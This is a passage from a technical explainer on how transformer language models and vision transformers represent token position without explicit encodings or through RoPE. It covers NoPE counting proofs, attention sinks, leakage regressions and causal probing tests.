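Haviv and colleagues then probed the 1.3-billion-parameter models for the token index after each of their 24 layers. In the model without an encoding, the probe did no better than a random baseline at the first layer. Within four layers, it could decode the index with lower error than in the ALiBi model. By the middle layers, it was about as accurate as on the model with a learned table, which receives the index directly in its input. In the last layers, the error rose again in all the models, possibly because those layers prepare the next-token prediction, which depends less on the exact index.

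They also tested whether word order matters to the predictions of a NoPE model trained on WikiText-103. For each of 100 inputs, they picked a random token, shuffled all the tokens before it, and measured the loss on that token alone. The average loss rose from about 4 to about 11.

Haviv and colleagues concluded that the model uses the positional information it acquires. The result shows that its predictions depend on order, but it is little evidence that they depend on the token index. Shuffling breaks up the phrases in the prefix, which would hurt even a model that tracks only which words are adjacent. It also usually changes the last token of the prefix, and even a one-layer model's prediction depends on that token. Shuffling everything except the last token would have been a cleaner test.

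### Counting with the BOS token

The mask isn't always enough to make the index decodable. If the input is one word repeated, such as "dog dog dog", attention in the first layer averages identical vectors at every position, so all the outputs are identical, and the same happens in every later layer. A NoPE decoder therefore can't count identical tokens unless something, such as a BOS token, marks the start of the input.

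Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, used this to prove that a single layer of a NoPE decoder can recover the index. Let t be the number of tokens that the current token may attend to, including itself and BOS, so that t is the token index plus one. The construction needs three entries of each token's vector:

1. The first entry is 1 for every token. The key matrix reads only this entry, so all keys are the same, all logits in a row are equal, and softmax gives each of the t tokens a weight of 1/t.
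2. The second entry is 1 for BOS and 0 for every other token. The value matrix copies this entry, so the weighted average is 1/t × 1 plus a sum of zeros, which is 1/t.
3. The third entry starts at 0, and the layer writes the result, 1/t, into it. The feed-forward network then converts 1/t into t.

This is their first theorem. It shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. The signal also becomes very weak late in the input:

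| t | 1/t | Change from t to t + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.001000 | 0.000000999 |
| 1,001 | 0.000999 | 0.000000997 |

The value 1/t changes about 167,000 times less from the 1,000th token to the next than from the second to the third. To turn 1/t back into t, the feed-forward network has to magnify differences by a factor of about t², which is a million at t = 1,000. This is possible in exact arithmetic. The theoretical computer science paper *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) uses 1/i as the code for position i without loss of generality, but it assumes that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. Separating 1/1,000 from 1/1,001 takes about 20 binary places. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the two values round to the same number.

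Uneven attention is a larger problem than rounding. In a trained model, the text's content affects the logits, so BOS won't receive exactly 1/t of the attention. If its share is 1% too high, the implied value of t is about 1% too low, an error of 0.03 tokens at t = 3 but 10 tokens at t = 1,000. A 1/t code therefore distinguishes the beginning of a long input from the middle, but it separates neighbouring late tokens poorly. This matches the NoPE probes, which became less precise late in the input.

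### Signals that need no BOS token

If the tokens differ, averaging over more of them leaves other traces. Chi and colleagues analysed the variance of the entries within one token's vector. When the entries have a mean of zero, this variance is the vector's squared length divided by the number of entries. If attention is even and the value vectors are random and independent, averaging t of them divides the variance by t, because the random entries partly cancel.

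They derived the exact size of the effect for an untrained model, whose small random weights make all the logits nearly equal, so attention is spread almost evenly. With 768 entries per vector and initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first layer's attention output at position t has a variance of 0.094/t. The variance is 0.094 for the first token, 0.00094 for the hundredth and 0.00018 for the last of 512.

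This signal can survive layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to about the same length, because the model first adds the attention output to the token's own embedding. The embedding has a variance of 0.0004 at every position, but its share of the combined variance rises from 0.4% at the first token to 68% at the 512th, and rescaling doesn't change these proportions.

To test whether the architecture alone is enough to encode position, Chi and colleagues froze a 12-layer NoPE network with random weights, fed it random vectors instead of words, and trained a two-layer probe on its outputs. The probe could predict position, and its error fell as the number of layers increased. Neither the weights nor the inputs contained anything learned from text, so the information had to come from the mask and the averaging.

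Chi and colleagues then trained a NoPE model on web text. In its lowest layer, attention was still nearly even and variance still shrank with position, but the higher layers departed from the theory. They acknowledge that real text also repeats words, which weakens the cancellation the theory relies on.

The theory explains some of the earlier results. The variance flattens out as t grows, so late positions are harder to read. In an encoder, every token averages over the whole input, so the variance is the same at every position and carries no information about position.

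Vectors at nearby positions are also more similar to each other. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, traced this to the overlap between contexts. Tokens 9 and 10 average over almost the same set, while tokens 1 and 10 share only one member. For even attention over perpendicular value vectors of equal length, the cosine similarity between the averages of the first s and the first t tokens (with s < t) works out as

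cos = √(s/t)

The tenth average has a similarity of 0.949 with the ninth and 0.316 with the first. This signal also fades at later positions, where the thousandth average has a similarity of 0.9995 with the 999th and 0.9990 with the 998th.

Zuo and colleagues measured how often the closer of two earlier tokens was also the more similar one, where 0.5 is chance. They trained six-layer models on four tasks that depend on order, such as adding three-digit numbers and reversing a string of digits. They also calculated a corresponding score for how consistently the variance fell with position. The table shows the scores after training, averaged over the four tasks.

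| Layer | Similarity score | Variance score |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

Variance is the better indicator after the first layer, but it becomes unreliable in later layers. Similarity still tracks distance fairly well there. In untrained models, the similarity score was already at least 0.97 after one layer, but it fell to 0.55 when Zuo and colleagues made the standard deviation of the initial weights ten times larger. This fits the even-averaging explanation, because larger weights make the logits less equal.

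In almost every layer, a probe given only a token's similarity to the last token in the sequence predicted position better than probes given the variance or the full vector. However, this comparison favours similarity because it uses the last token as a fixed reference point, which the causal mask prevents a decoder from using when it processes earlier tokens.

On the untrained models, the probe with the full vector did worst, which seems to contradict Chi and colleagues. But Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on 0 to 4, with only 1,600 examples for each. Predicting position for unseen tokens is harder. Zuo and colleagues conclude that neither similarity nor variance fully explains how their models reach 100% accuracy on tasks that depend on position.

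All these signals come from averaging over a growing context, and there is direct evidence that trained models average this way. In the 24-layer model without encodings, Irie and colleagues found that layers 2 and 3 spread attention roughly evenly over all positions, while layers 4 to 9 concentrated on nearby words. This order is consistent with Haviv and colleagues' later finding that the position index can be decoded within four layers, although the two groups studied different models.

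### Attending to the previous token

Knowing the index is useful for language mainly if it lets a model work out relative offsets. The second theorem from Kazemnejad and colleagues shows how a NoPE decoder can do this. Suppose the first layer has written each token's t into its vector, next to an entry that is always 1. A head in a later layer can then build a query that contains (1, −t) for the current token and a key that contains (i, 1) for the token at position i. Their dot product is

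1 × i + (−t) × 1 = i − t

The remaining entries of the query and key add a content score, so the logit is that score minus the distance t − i, which is the form ALiBi uses.

This is compatible with the proof by Barbero and colleagues that a single NoPE head can't make every token attend to the one before it, because the two results apply to different inputs. In the first layer of a NoPE model, a token's vector depends only on the token. Whatever its weights, a head that makes c attend mostly to b in (a, b, c) computes the same logits in (b, a, c), so c again attends mostly to b, which is now two places back. In the second layer, the vectors can contain position as well as content, so the argument no longer applies.

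As with ALiBi, the distance penalty alone doesn't produce a previous-token head. But a feed-forward network can write other functions of position, including the square. A query containing (−1, 2(t − 1)) and a key containing (i², i) have the dot product

−i² + 2i(t − 1) = (t − 1)² − (i − (t − 1))²

The first term on the right is the same for every i, so it cancels in the softmax. The second is largest at i = t − 1, the previous token. If the head multiplies these logits by 5 and content has no effect, the previous token receives about 99% of the attention.

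This head needs accurate estimates of position. If the current token's estimate is off by more than half a token and the other estimates are correct, the head attends most to the wrong token. A 1% error is that large by about t = 50. Errors that neighbouring tokens share matter less, because an equal percentage error in both estimates barely changes the difference between them. Neighbours average over nearly the same context, so they probably share much of their error. A NoPE model could therefore find the previous token more reliably than the accuracy of its position estimates suggests.

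Attending to the current token is easier, because content alone usually suffices. Irie and colleagues found that the first layer of their model without encodings mostly did this, and took it as a sign that the model was aware of the new word's position. But a word's query can also single out that word by matching its key, as long as the word occurs only once. If it occurs twice, both copies have the same key and receive equal weight. This might explain why, in the same model, common words such as "the", "and" and "to", which often occur more than once in a sentence, attended to the start-of-sentence token instead.

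Experiments with copying suggest that deeper NoPE models do learn to look back a fixed distance. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained small models to copy strings of unique tokens. In the usual solution, one layer records the token before each one, and a later layer uses that record to find the next token. In two harder versions, the model had to output every second or every third token, which requires looking two or three places back.

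On strings of up to 128 tokens, the longest in training, NoPE models averaged at least 99.7% on all three versions, counting only runs in which the model learned the task. The selected NoPE models all had five layers, the most the search allowed, while the models with learned absolute embeddings had two layers of one head each. One would expect the extra depth if a NoPE model has to build its positional information before using it, but Huang and colleagues also chose the settings for accuracy on longer strings, so five layers may not be the minimum.

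It is less clear which scheme NoPE models learn in general. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the attention patterns of trained models and found that NoPE most resembled T5's relative biases and least resembled absolute embeddings and RoPE. They concluded that NoPE learns a relative scheme in practice. But for each layer they used only the distance between the two most similar heads, so a single similar pair could make two layers look alike.

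Wu and colleagues argue that the mask only biases the model towards earlier tokens, and doesn't imitate a positional encoding. This bias does distinguish between word orders, as the table of even attention shows, but it doesn't explain why some layers in trained models concentrate on nearby words, or how a NoPE model learns to output every third token of a string.

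## Tracing absolute position in rotary language models

RoPE lets position affect the attention logits only through the offsets between tokens, yet trained RoPE decoders distinguish absolute positions. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, ran 1,000 web texts of 1,024 tokens through Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-8B and averaged the attention logits over texts and heads. If only offsets mattered, the average logit between a token and the one ten places back would be about the same at index 20 as at index 900. They found no dependence on absolute position in the first layer. In later layers, the average for a given offset varied with the index by up to about 1 in either direction, while logits in these models typically lie between −10 and 10.

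A simulation suggests that the causal mask causes this pattern. Kim and colleagues fed random vectors to a transformer with RoPE but no learned weights. A similar pattern appeared from the second layer on, and it vanished when they removed the mask. A RoPE decoder is a NoPE decoder with rotations added, so it can use the same signals from the mask. Those signals depend on how many tokens come before a given token, not on the position number a program assigns to it.

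### Three places to look

Position can show up in three kinds of activation, and a successful probe means something different in each.

| Activations | How position gets in | What a successful probe shows |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | through the attention outputs of earlier layers | the network has computed something about position |
| Queries and keys before rotation | from the residual stream, through Wq and Wk | position can affect the logits in ways that the offset doesn't explain |
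| Keys after rotation | through the rotation itself | possibly only that the program rotated the keys |

Rotated keys are easy to misread because the unrotated keys in one head are so similar. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares rotated and unrotated keys in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, the keys in a head mostly point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities generally close to 1. In Llama, a single direction accounts for over 75% of their total squared length on average. This clustering hardly changes as the input gets longer. Rotation moves each key along fixed circles by an amount that depends on its position, which spreads the cluster out.

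The rotated keys of such a head are therefore close to a single vector rotated by a different angle at each position, so a probe should be able to recover a token's position from its rotated key even if the model has computed nothing about absolute position.

The same issue affects anyone who reads keys from a cache. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and the stored keys often include the rotation. In an example from *KVBoost* (2026), a key cached at index 50 needs a further rotation by 1,000 places before a program can reuse it at index 1,050. The system in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) instead stores unrotated keys and rotates them on reuse. Models with latent attention, a compressed form of attention, store both unrotated and rotated information. *Kamera* (2026) describes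 an unrotated content vector and a separate rotated key of 64 numbers.

A key's rotation is easy to undo because the token's position index is known. But as *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) points out, the key still reflects the context in which the model computed it, so any positional information that reached the key through the residual stream remains after the rotation is undone.

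### The same text 64 times

Feeding a model identical text at different positions keeps the local content constant. Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Short Data, Long Context* with Llama-4 Scout, a Meta model in which some layers use RoPE and others have no positional encoding. They repeated a block of 2,048 tokens, including a BOS token at the start and an end marker, 64 times to fill a window of 131,072 tokens, then compared the activations at the last token before each end marker.

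Before rotation, the query vectors were the same in all 64 copies. These must be first-layer queries, which depend only on the token's embedding. After rotation, the other copies' queries were less similar to the first copy's, and the similarity rose and fell unevenly with distance. The copies' activations then grew further apart from layer to layer. At the output, the ten most likely next tokens stayed largely the same, but their probabilities and ranking shifted.

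Huber and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter student model by distillation, in which a small model learns to match the output probabilities of a larger teacher. The training data were short documents packed into 128,000-token windows, with a mask that stopped tokens from attending to other documents. The distilled model retrieved information from long inputs better than a student trained on the same data by ordinary next-token prediction. To explain this, they propose that RoPE changes the teacher's outputs according to position and that the student learns from these changes, though they describe their evidence as correlational.

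Rotation alone can't produce the divergence between copies. If the copies can't attend to one another, the offsets between tokens are the same in every copy, and exact RoPE gives 64 identical results. If they can, the last copy has 63 earlier copies in its context and the first has none, so the divergence reflects the causal mask and the growing context as well as the rotations. The experiment shows that identical queries can lead to different activations later in the network, but it doesn't identify the cause.

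They also compared the student's queries before and after the long-context training phase. The slowest pairs changed most, and the size of the change didn't grow with position. This is expected because they raised the base of the frequency formula from 10,000 to 500,000 between the phases, which leaves the fastest pair's speed unchanged but slows the slowest pair by a factor of nearly 50.

Rounding could make even isolated copies diverge. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shifted every position index in Llama-2-7B by the same amount and measured the change in attention weights over 50 texts of 4,096 tokens. The weights changed with the 16-bit format bfloat16 but not with 32-bit numbers. Attention to the first token accounted for most of the change, and the discrepancy in its logits grew with the length of the input.

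The size of the effect depended on training as well as the number format, since a model with random weights showed much less of it. Wang and colleagues also found that long-context models scored better if the position indices restarted at each document during training. In exact arithmetic, restarting them makes no difference when documents can't attend to each other. Rounding is thus a separate source of information about absolute position, and it depends on the assigned index rather than the number of preceding tokens.

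### Measuring leakage

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, tried to measure how much each source contributes. They use "leakage" for dependence on absolute position that the offset doesn't explain. For each attention head, they fit two regressions to the logits ℓ(i, j), where i is the index of the query and j that of the key:

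baseline: ℓ(i, j) = f(i − j) + error
full: ℓ(i, j) = f(i − j) + a·i + b·j + error

The function f has a separate free value for every offset, so the baseline is "saturated", meaning that no other function of the offset could fit better. RoPE's effect is a sum of cosines, so a straight-line baseline would miss most of it, and part of it could then appear in the second regression as an effect of absolute position. Leakage is the increase in R² from the baseline to the full model.

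Suppose the logits at offset 1 are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for queries at indices 10, 20 and 30. The baseline must give all three the same prediction, 1.2, while the full model can fit the rise. Because f already accounts for everything that depends on i − j, the two extra terms together add only one linear trend along the sequence. A line fits poorly when an effect occurs in the first few tokens and then levels off, so the measure can understate such an effect.

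Ruscio and colleagues propose two sources of leakage. One is the softmax denominator. If the logits depend only on offset, the weight that token i gives to token j is

exp(f(i − j)) / Zᵢ,  where Zᵢ = exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(i))

The numerator depends only on the offset, but under a causal mask the denominator has i + 1 terms. The table shows the weight on the previous token in two simple heads, one with equal logits and one whose logits fall by 0.5 per position.

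| Query index i | Equal logits | Logits falling by 0.5 per place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.378 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.251 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.240 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.239 |

In the head that favours nearby tokens, the attention weight almost stops changing by index 10 because the extra terms in the softmax denominator are tiny. This source of position information should therefore matter mainly at the start of the input.

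The other source is the residual stream. If earlier layers have written position-dependent content into it, that content enters the queries and keys, and rotation doesn't remove it.

To separate the causal mask's contribution to the leakage from the residual stream's, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask, so that every query had the same number of terms in its softmax denominator. They attribute the leakage that disappeared to the mask and the rest to the residual stream.

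### What the ablations found

The main tests used Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens, drawn equally from four topics. For each head, Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 token pairs. They also disabled RoPE, either by leaving out the rotations or by shuffling the frequencies among coordinate pairs. The table gives the mean leakage over all heads.

| Model | Unchanged | No rotation | Shuffled frequencies | No mask |
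|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0143 | 0.0413 | 0.0388 | 0.0051 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.0153 | 0.0496 | 0.0370 | 0.0014 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.0182 | 0.0391 | 0.0386 | 0.0022 |

In the unchanged models, absolute position explains less than 2% of the variance in an average head, though it explains more in some heads, up to 24% in Mistral. In Llama, the average was about the same on random tokens as on Wikipedia text, so typical openings or sentence structure can't explain the effect.

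Removing the mask cut leakage by 64% in Llama, 91% in Qwen and 88% in Mistral. Disabling RoPE raised leakage by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the model and the method. Ruscio and colleagues take this rise to mean that the rotations normally obscure positional content in the queries and keys. The rise could also have a simpler explanation, because leakage is a share of the total variance and disabling RoPE removes variance that depends on the offset. The same absolute effect can then make up a larger share.

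Most of the leakage occurs early in the input. The next table breaks it down by the index of the query.

| Query index | Llama, mask / no mask | Qwen, mask / no mask | Mistral, mask / no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 / 0.114 | 0.254 / 0.050 | 0.313 / 0.161 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 / 0.090 | 0.065 / 0.015 | 0.070 / 0.078 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 / 0.036 | 0.027 / 0.005 | 0.036 / 0.033 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 / 0.018 | 0.016 / 0.003 | 0.017 / 0.016 |
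| 200–255 | 0.003 / 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.001 | 0.003 / 0.001 |

Leakage falls by a factor of about four after the first five tokens and is small after the first 25, as the denominator account predicts. But in Llama and Mistral, removing the mask has a clear effect only on the first five tokens and almost none between indices 5 and 49.

Some of this concentration may come from the first token alone. Queries at indices 0 to 4 form fifteen possible query-key pairs, and the key is at index 0 in five of them. A head that attends strongly to the first token whatever the query will therefore show a good deal of leakage in this range, even if it treats all other positions alike.

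### The token at index 0

Under a causal mask, the token at index 0 can attend only to itself, so its activation in every layer depends only on its embedding. If every input starts with the same BOS token, the activation at index 0 is the same in every prompt. Ruscio and colleagues confirmed this on eight prompts in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral, where the variation between prompts was exactly zero in every layer they measured. This follows from the mask, so the measurement is mainly a check on the software.

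The size of the activation at index 0 is harder to predict. In Llama-3.2-3B, its length grows from 1.1 at the embedding to 20 after the first layer and 594 after the sixth. That last value is about 14 times the typical length in the middle of an input. Ning and colleagues had seen the same spike at index 0 in GPT-2 and LLaMA.

A BOS token isn't necessary for the spike. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, removed it from Llama models and found that the activation at index 0 still converged on nearly the same direction within two layers, whatever word stood there. They explain this by the length of the attention output. If the value vectors have length 1 and each has cosine α with a common direction, the expected squared length of their weighted average is

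α² + (1 − α²) × (sum of the squared attention weights)

The token at index 0 can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is 1. Later tokens spread their attention over several values, which partly cancel, so their outputs tend to be shorter. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B without BOS, the average output length was 0.87 at index 0, 0.73 at index 4, 0.63 at index 16 and 0.59 at index 64. The feed-forward networks then amplify the distinctive output at index 0. This averaging signal, measured here in a trained RoPE model, is the same kind that Chi and colleagues derived for NoPE models, and both flatten out as the index grows.

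The token at index 0 usually becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever the content. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve still has to put its attention somewhere. Wertheimer and colleagues found that queries and keys tend to point in opposing directions, which makes most of their dot products negative. The key at index 0 is unusually short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero and therefore larger than most others. If the sink's logit is 0 and each of 100 other tokens has a logit of −6, the sink receives 80% of the attention.

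Ruscio and colleagues concluded that the sink belongs to the BOS token rather than to the first position. When they moved BOS to index 8, a strong sink appeared there in both Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral. But in Llama, index 0 still received an average attention weight of 0.59 in its strongest head. In a similar test, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) swapped BOS with the sixteenth token in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*. The table gives the share of heads whose average attention to a position exceeded 0.3.

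| Model | First position, normal input | First position, BOS moved | Sixteenth position, BOS moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98% | 17% | 64% |

Mistral's attention sink mostly follows the BOS token. The Llama models have one sink for BOS and another for the first position. Peng and colleagues found the same difference when they removed BOS. Training also affects where a sink forms. In *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), a fixed token inserted during pre-training became the sink only if it was within about 16 tokens of the start.

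Kiya and colleagues also tested why the first position becomes a sink. Giving the first key the rotation of a randomly chosen later index barely changed the sink in Llama-3.2-3B, which appeared in 91% of heads instead of 92%. Forcing the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as the first token must, created a new sink there in 74% of Llama's heads but only 15% of Mistral's. This is direct causal evidence that the mask, rather than the rotation of the first key, produces the positional sink in Llama. Sinks can form differently in other architectures, such as GPT-2-style models, where Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found that the position table contributes to the sink (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026).

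A fixed token at index 0 also lets a relative scheme express absolute position. The offset between token i and BOS is i, so the rotated logit between them depends on the absolute index. If the queries are similar across positions, the attention to BOS varies with i, and so does the amount of BOS's value vector that the head writes into the residual stream. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) describes such a head in a protein model, which attends to BOS and helps the model predict methionine, the usual first amino acid, at the start of the chain. Without the rotations, the isolated circuit predicted methionine at every position. Vision models with RoPE also need a fixed reference point, which *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) traces mainly to the edge of the image.

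To test how much index 0 contributes to leakage, Ruscio and colleagues changed it in Llama-3.2-3B with the mask removed and measured the effect on queries at indices 0 to 4.

| Change at index 0 | Leakage | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.115 | |
| Random token's embedding in place of BOS | 0.068 | −40% |
| Average mid-text activation, in layer 11 only | 0.089 | −22% |
| Average mid-text activation, in every layer | 0.147 | +28% |

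They infer that 40% of the residual-stream component at early positions comes from the BOS embedding. They attribute the rise in the last row to variation between prompts at a position that is normally constant. But the activation at index 0 is constant only under a causal mask. Without the mask, BOS attends to the whole passage, so its activation can vary between prompts even before any replacement. The experiment shows that the BOS embedding matters for early leakage, but not that BOS's isolation from the rest of the text is the reason.

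Heads that attend to the sink pass on some information about it. In Qwen, which has no BOS token, the identity of the first token explained 91% of the variance along the main direction of one such head's output, and 86% for another head. In Llama and Mistral, this signal is constant because the first token is always BOS.

### Attempts to localise the leakage

If a single direction or a small group of heads carried the positional information, removing that direction or those heads should remove most of the leakage. Ruscio and colleagues tried this in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 512 heads.

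| Removed | Fall in mean leakage |
|---|---|
| The direction that best predicts the index linearly | 3% |
| The 52 heads that attend most to the sink | 8% |
| 52 randomly chosen heads | 17% |

Random heads had a larger effect than the heads that attend to the sink, so the sink-attending heads aren't a special channel for absolute position. Ruscio and colleagues conclude that information about absolute position is spread over many directions and heads.

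The single-direction result is weaker evidence than it looks. By the paper's own accounting, the residual stream supplies only 18% of the leakage in this model, so a fall of 3% is about a sixth of what removing all residual content could achieve. Position may also lie on a curve that needs several dimensions, like GPT-2's helix, in which case removing one would leave the others intact. A fairer test would remove several directions at once and compare the effect with that of removing the same number of random ones.

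### How far the split holds

The division into a mask share and a residual share assumes that the two are additive. Ruscio and colleagues checked this indirectly by comparing their two ways of disabling RoPE, which should raise leakage by about the same factor if the assumption holds. The factors are close in Llama (2.9 and 2.7) and in Mistral (2.1 for both), but not in Qwen (3.2 and 2.4).

They also removed the mask without retraining. Every token could then attend to later tokens, which the models had never done in training, and activations changed throughout the network. Much of the positional content in a causal model's residual stream comes from the mask, so removing the mask eliminates some of that content as well as the effect on the denominator. The remaining leakage therefore isn't a clean measure of what the residual stream contributes in normal use.

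A more basic problem with the measure is that the reported results don't match the stated method. Ruscio and colleagues say they fitted the regressions to logits, but the softmax denominator affects only the normalised weights computed from them. In the first layer, queries and keys depend only on the tokens, so removing the mask can't change any logit between permitted pairs. All of the first layer's leakage should therefore survive, yet they report that only about half of it does in Mistral. One possible explanation is that they fitted the weights or their logarithms instead. In that case, part of the leakage follows from the definition of softmax and isn't evidence about the queries and keys. The averages from Kim and colleagues are easier to interpret, because they come from the logits themselves and show no absolute pattern in the first layer.

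The reported shares also conflict with one another. The table shows how much leakage remained without the mask, both for the whole model and for each layer.

| Model | Whole model | Mean of the layers | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 62% | 50–70% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 21% | 15–30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 12% | 66% | about 50–90% |

Every layer of a model has the same number of heads, so the whole-model share is a weighted average of the layers' shares and must lie between the lowest and highest of them. The whole-model figures are below the lowest layer share in all three models, by the most in Mistral. Adding up the leakage in all seven ranges of query index gives 61%, 20% and 65%, close to the layer means. The whole-model figures therefore seem to come from a different calculation.

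The comparison between architectures depends on whether the residual share is measured over the whole model or layer by layer. Over the whole model, Mistral's share is close to Qwen's and far below Llama's, but layer by layer it is the highest of the three and grows with depth. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this growth to sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a fixed number of recent tokens. But the 256-token test passages fit inside Mistral's window, so the window could have had an effect only through training. The researchers attribute Qwen's low share to its rescaled RoPE frequencies, but the three models also differ in size, training data and the use of BOS, and the study didn't vary these separately.

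## Testing whether a model uses the position that a probe reads

A model may not use the position that a probe can decode from its activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) lists this among the main limitations of probing. To test whether the model does use position, researchers have to change its activations and measure the effect on its output.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to complete strings of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). A probe could partly predict how many brackets were open at each point (correlation 0.67), but removing the directions the probe used didn't lower the model's accuracy. Blocking a closing bracket's attention to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by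 1.4. Further tests suggested that attention does use the decodable directions when it selects the matching bracket. Removing information without lowering accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model never uses it.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removal as a general test of use. Applied to position, it takes four steps:

1. Find the component that carries position, such as a direction in the residual stream or an attention head.
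2. Remove it and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. Remove a random component of equal size for comparison, because almost any damage can lower a model's performance.
4. After each removal, retrain the probe and measure both its accuracy and the model's performance on its task.

If the probe still succeeds, the removal missed some of the information. If the probe fails but the model performs as well as before, the model doesn't need the information the probe was reading. If the probe and the model both do much worse than after the random removal, the model probably uses that information. A further check, listed in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), is whether adding the information back restores performance.

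Removing information tests whether it is necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, tests whether the information is sufficient to change the answer. The shuffled-prefix test by Haviv and colleagues used neither method, because it changed the input text rather than a component inside the model.

### Patches, rows and columns

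The most complete test of this kind for position uses images. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* compares four vision transformers that use learned absolute embeddings with four that use RoPE. Each model cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into a 14 × 14 grid of square patches. The absolute models add a learned vector for each grid location before the first of their 12 layers. The rotary models rotate half of each head's coordinate pairs by an angle proportional to the patch's row and the other half by an angle proportional to its column. None of the models has a causal mask.

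Linear probes predict either a patch's exact location, where chance is 0.5%, or only its row or column, where chance is 7.1%. A second measure, from *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026), compares the cosine similarity of each pair of patches' activations with the patches' distance on the grid, counted in rows plus columns. For example, a patch at row 1, column 5 is three steps from one at row 3, column 6. The similarity-distance score is the rank correlation between similarity and closeness. It is 1 if nearer patches are always more similar, and about 0 if similarity is unrelated to distance.

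Neighbouring patches often look alike, as two pieces of sky do, so the score can be high without any positional information. Mannes measured scores of 0.57 to 0.64 in untrained models without positional encoding. Shuffling the contents of the patches before the first layer, while keeping the positional signal in place, removes this problem. Neighbouring locations then hold unrelated pieces of the image, so any remaining structure must come from position. With shuffled patches, the score of trained models without an encoding fell to almost zero, while models with learned, sinusoidal or rotary encodings kept much of their structure. The probe results and similarity-distance scores below come from shuffled patches, and the classification results come from normal images.

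### Twenty features in an absolute model

The researchers looked for the components that carry position using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a short list of active features, each with its own direction, and rebuilds the vector from that list. Theirs had 3,840 features, at most 64 of which could be active for each patch. They trained it on the vectors entering the third layer of the main absolute model, which had learned to classify labelled photographs.

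For each of the 196 locations, they picked the feature most specific to its row and the one most specific to its column. Many locations shared a feature, so this produced only 20 features, ten for rows and ten for columns. Nine of the row features each respond to a band of one or two adjacent rows, and nine of the column features do the same for columns. Together, the bands tile the grid. Each feature responds to the same band whatever the image shows. The other three absolute models had 18 to 24 such features.

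The next table shows how well a probe could identify a patch's exact location after the researchers set some of these features to zero.

| Features set to zero | Exact-location accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.7% |
| 4 positional | 95.9% |
| 8 positional | 60.5% |
| 12 positional | 44.0% |
| 16 positional | 33.2% |
| All 20 positional | 22.9% |
| 20 random | 99.1% |

The row and column features are largely separate. Zeroing only the row features lowered the R² of a probe for the row from 0.99 to 0.52 and hardly affected the probe for the column. Zeroing the column features lowered the column probe's R² from 0.99 to 0.71 and hardly affected the row probe.

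The random set in the table is a weak control. The positional features are active on 14–31% of patches, but the median feature is active on fewer than 0.5%, so zeroing 20 random features changes very little. The researchers therefore also zeroed random sets with similar activity and strength. This still left the probe and the similarity-distance score intact, which is much better evidence that the 20 positional features are special.

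A more serious problem is that the autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the part it misses also contains position information. When the researchers zeroed the 20 features and then added the missing part back, the probe's accuracy was 67% in the main model and 57–93% across all four models. The similarity-distance score stayed low, at 0.25 or less. The features therefore carry most of the grid-like structure but far from all of the decodable position information, so the fall to 22.9% overstates how much of that information they carry.

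### Giving a patch the wrong position

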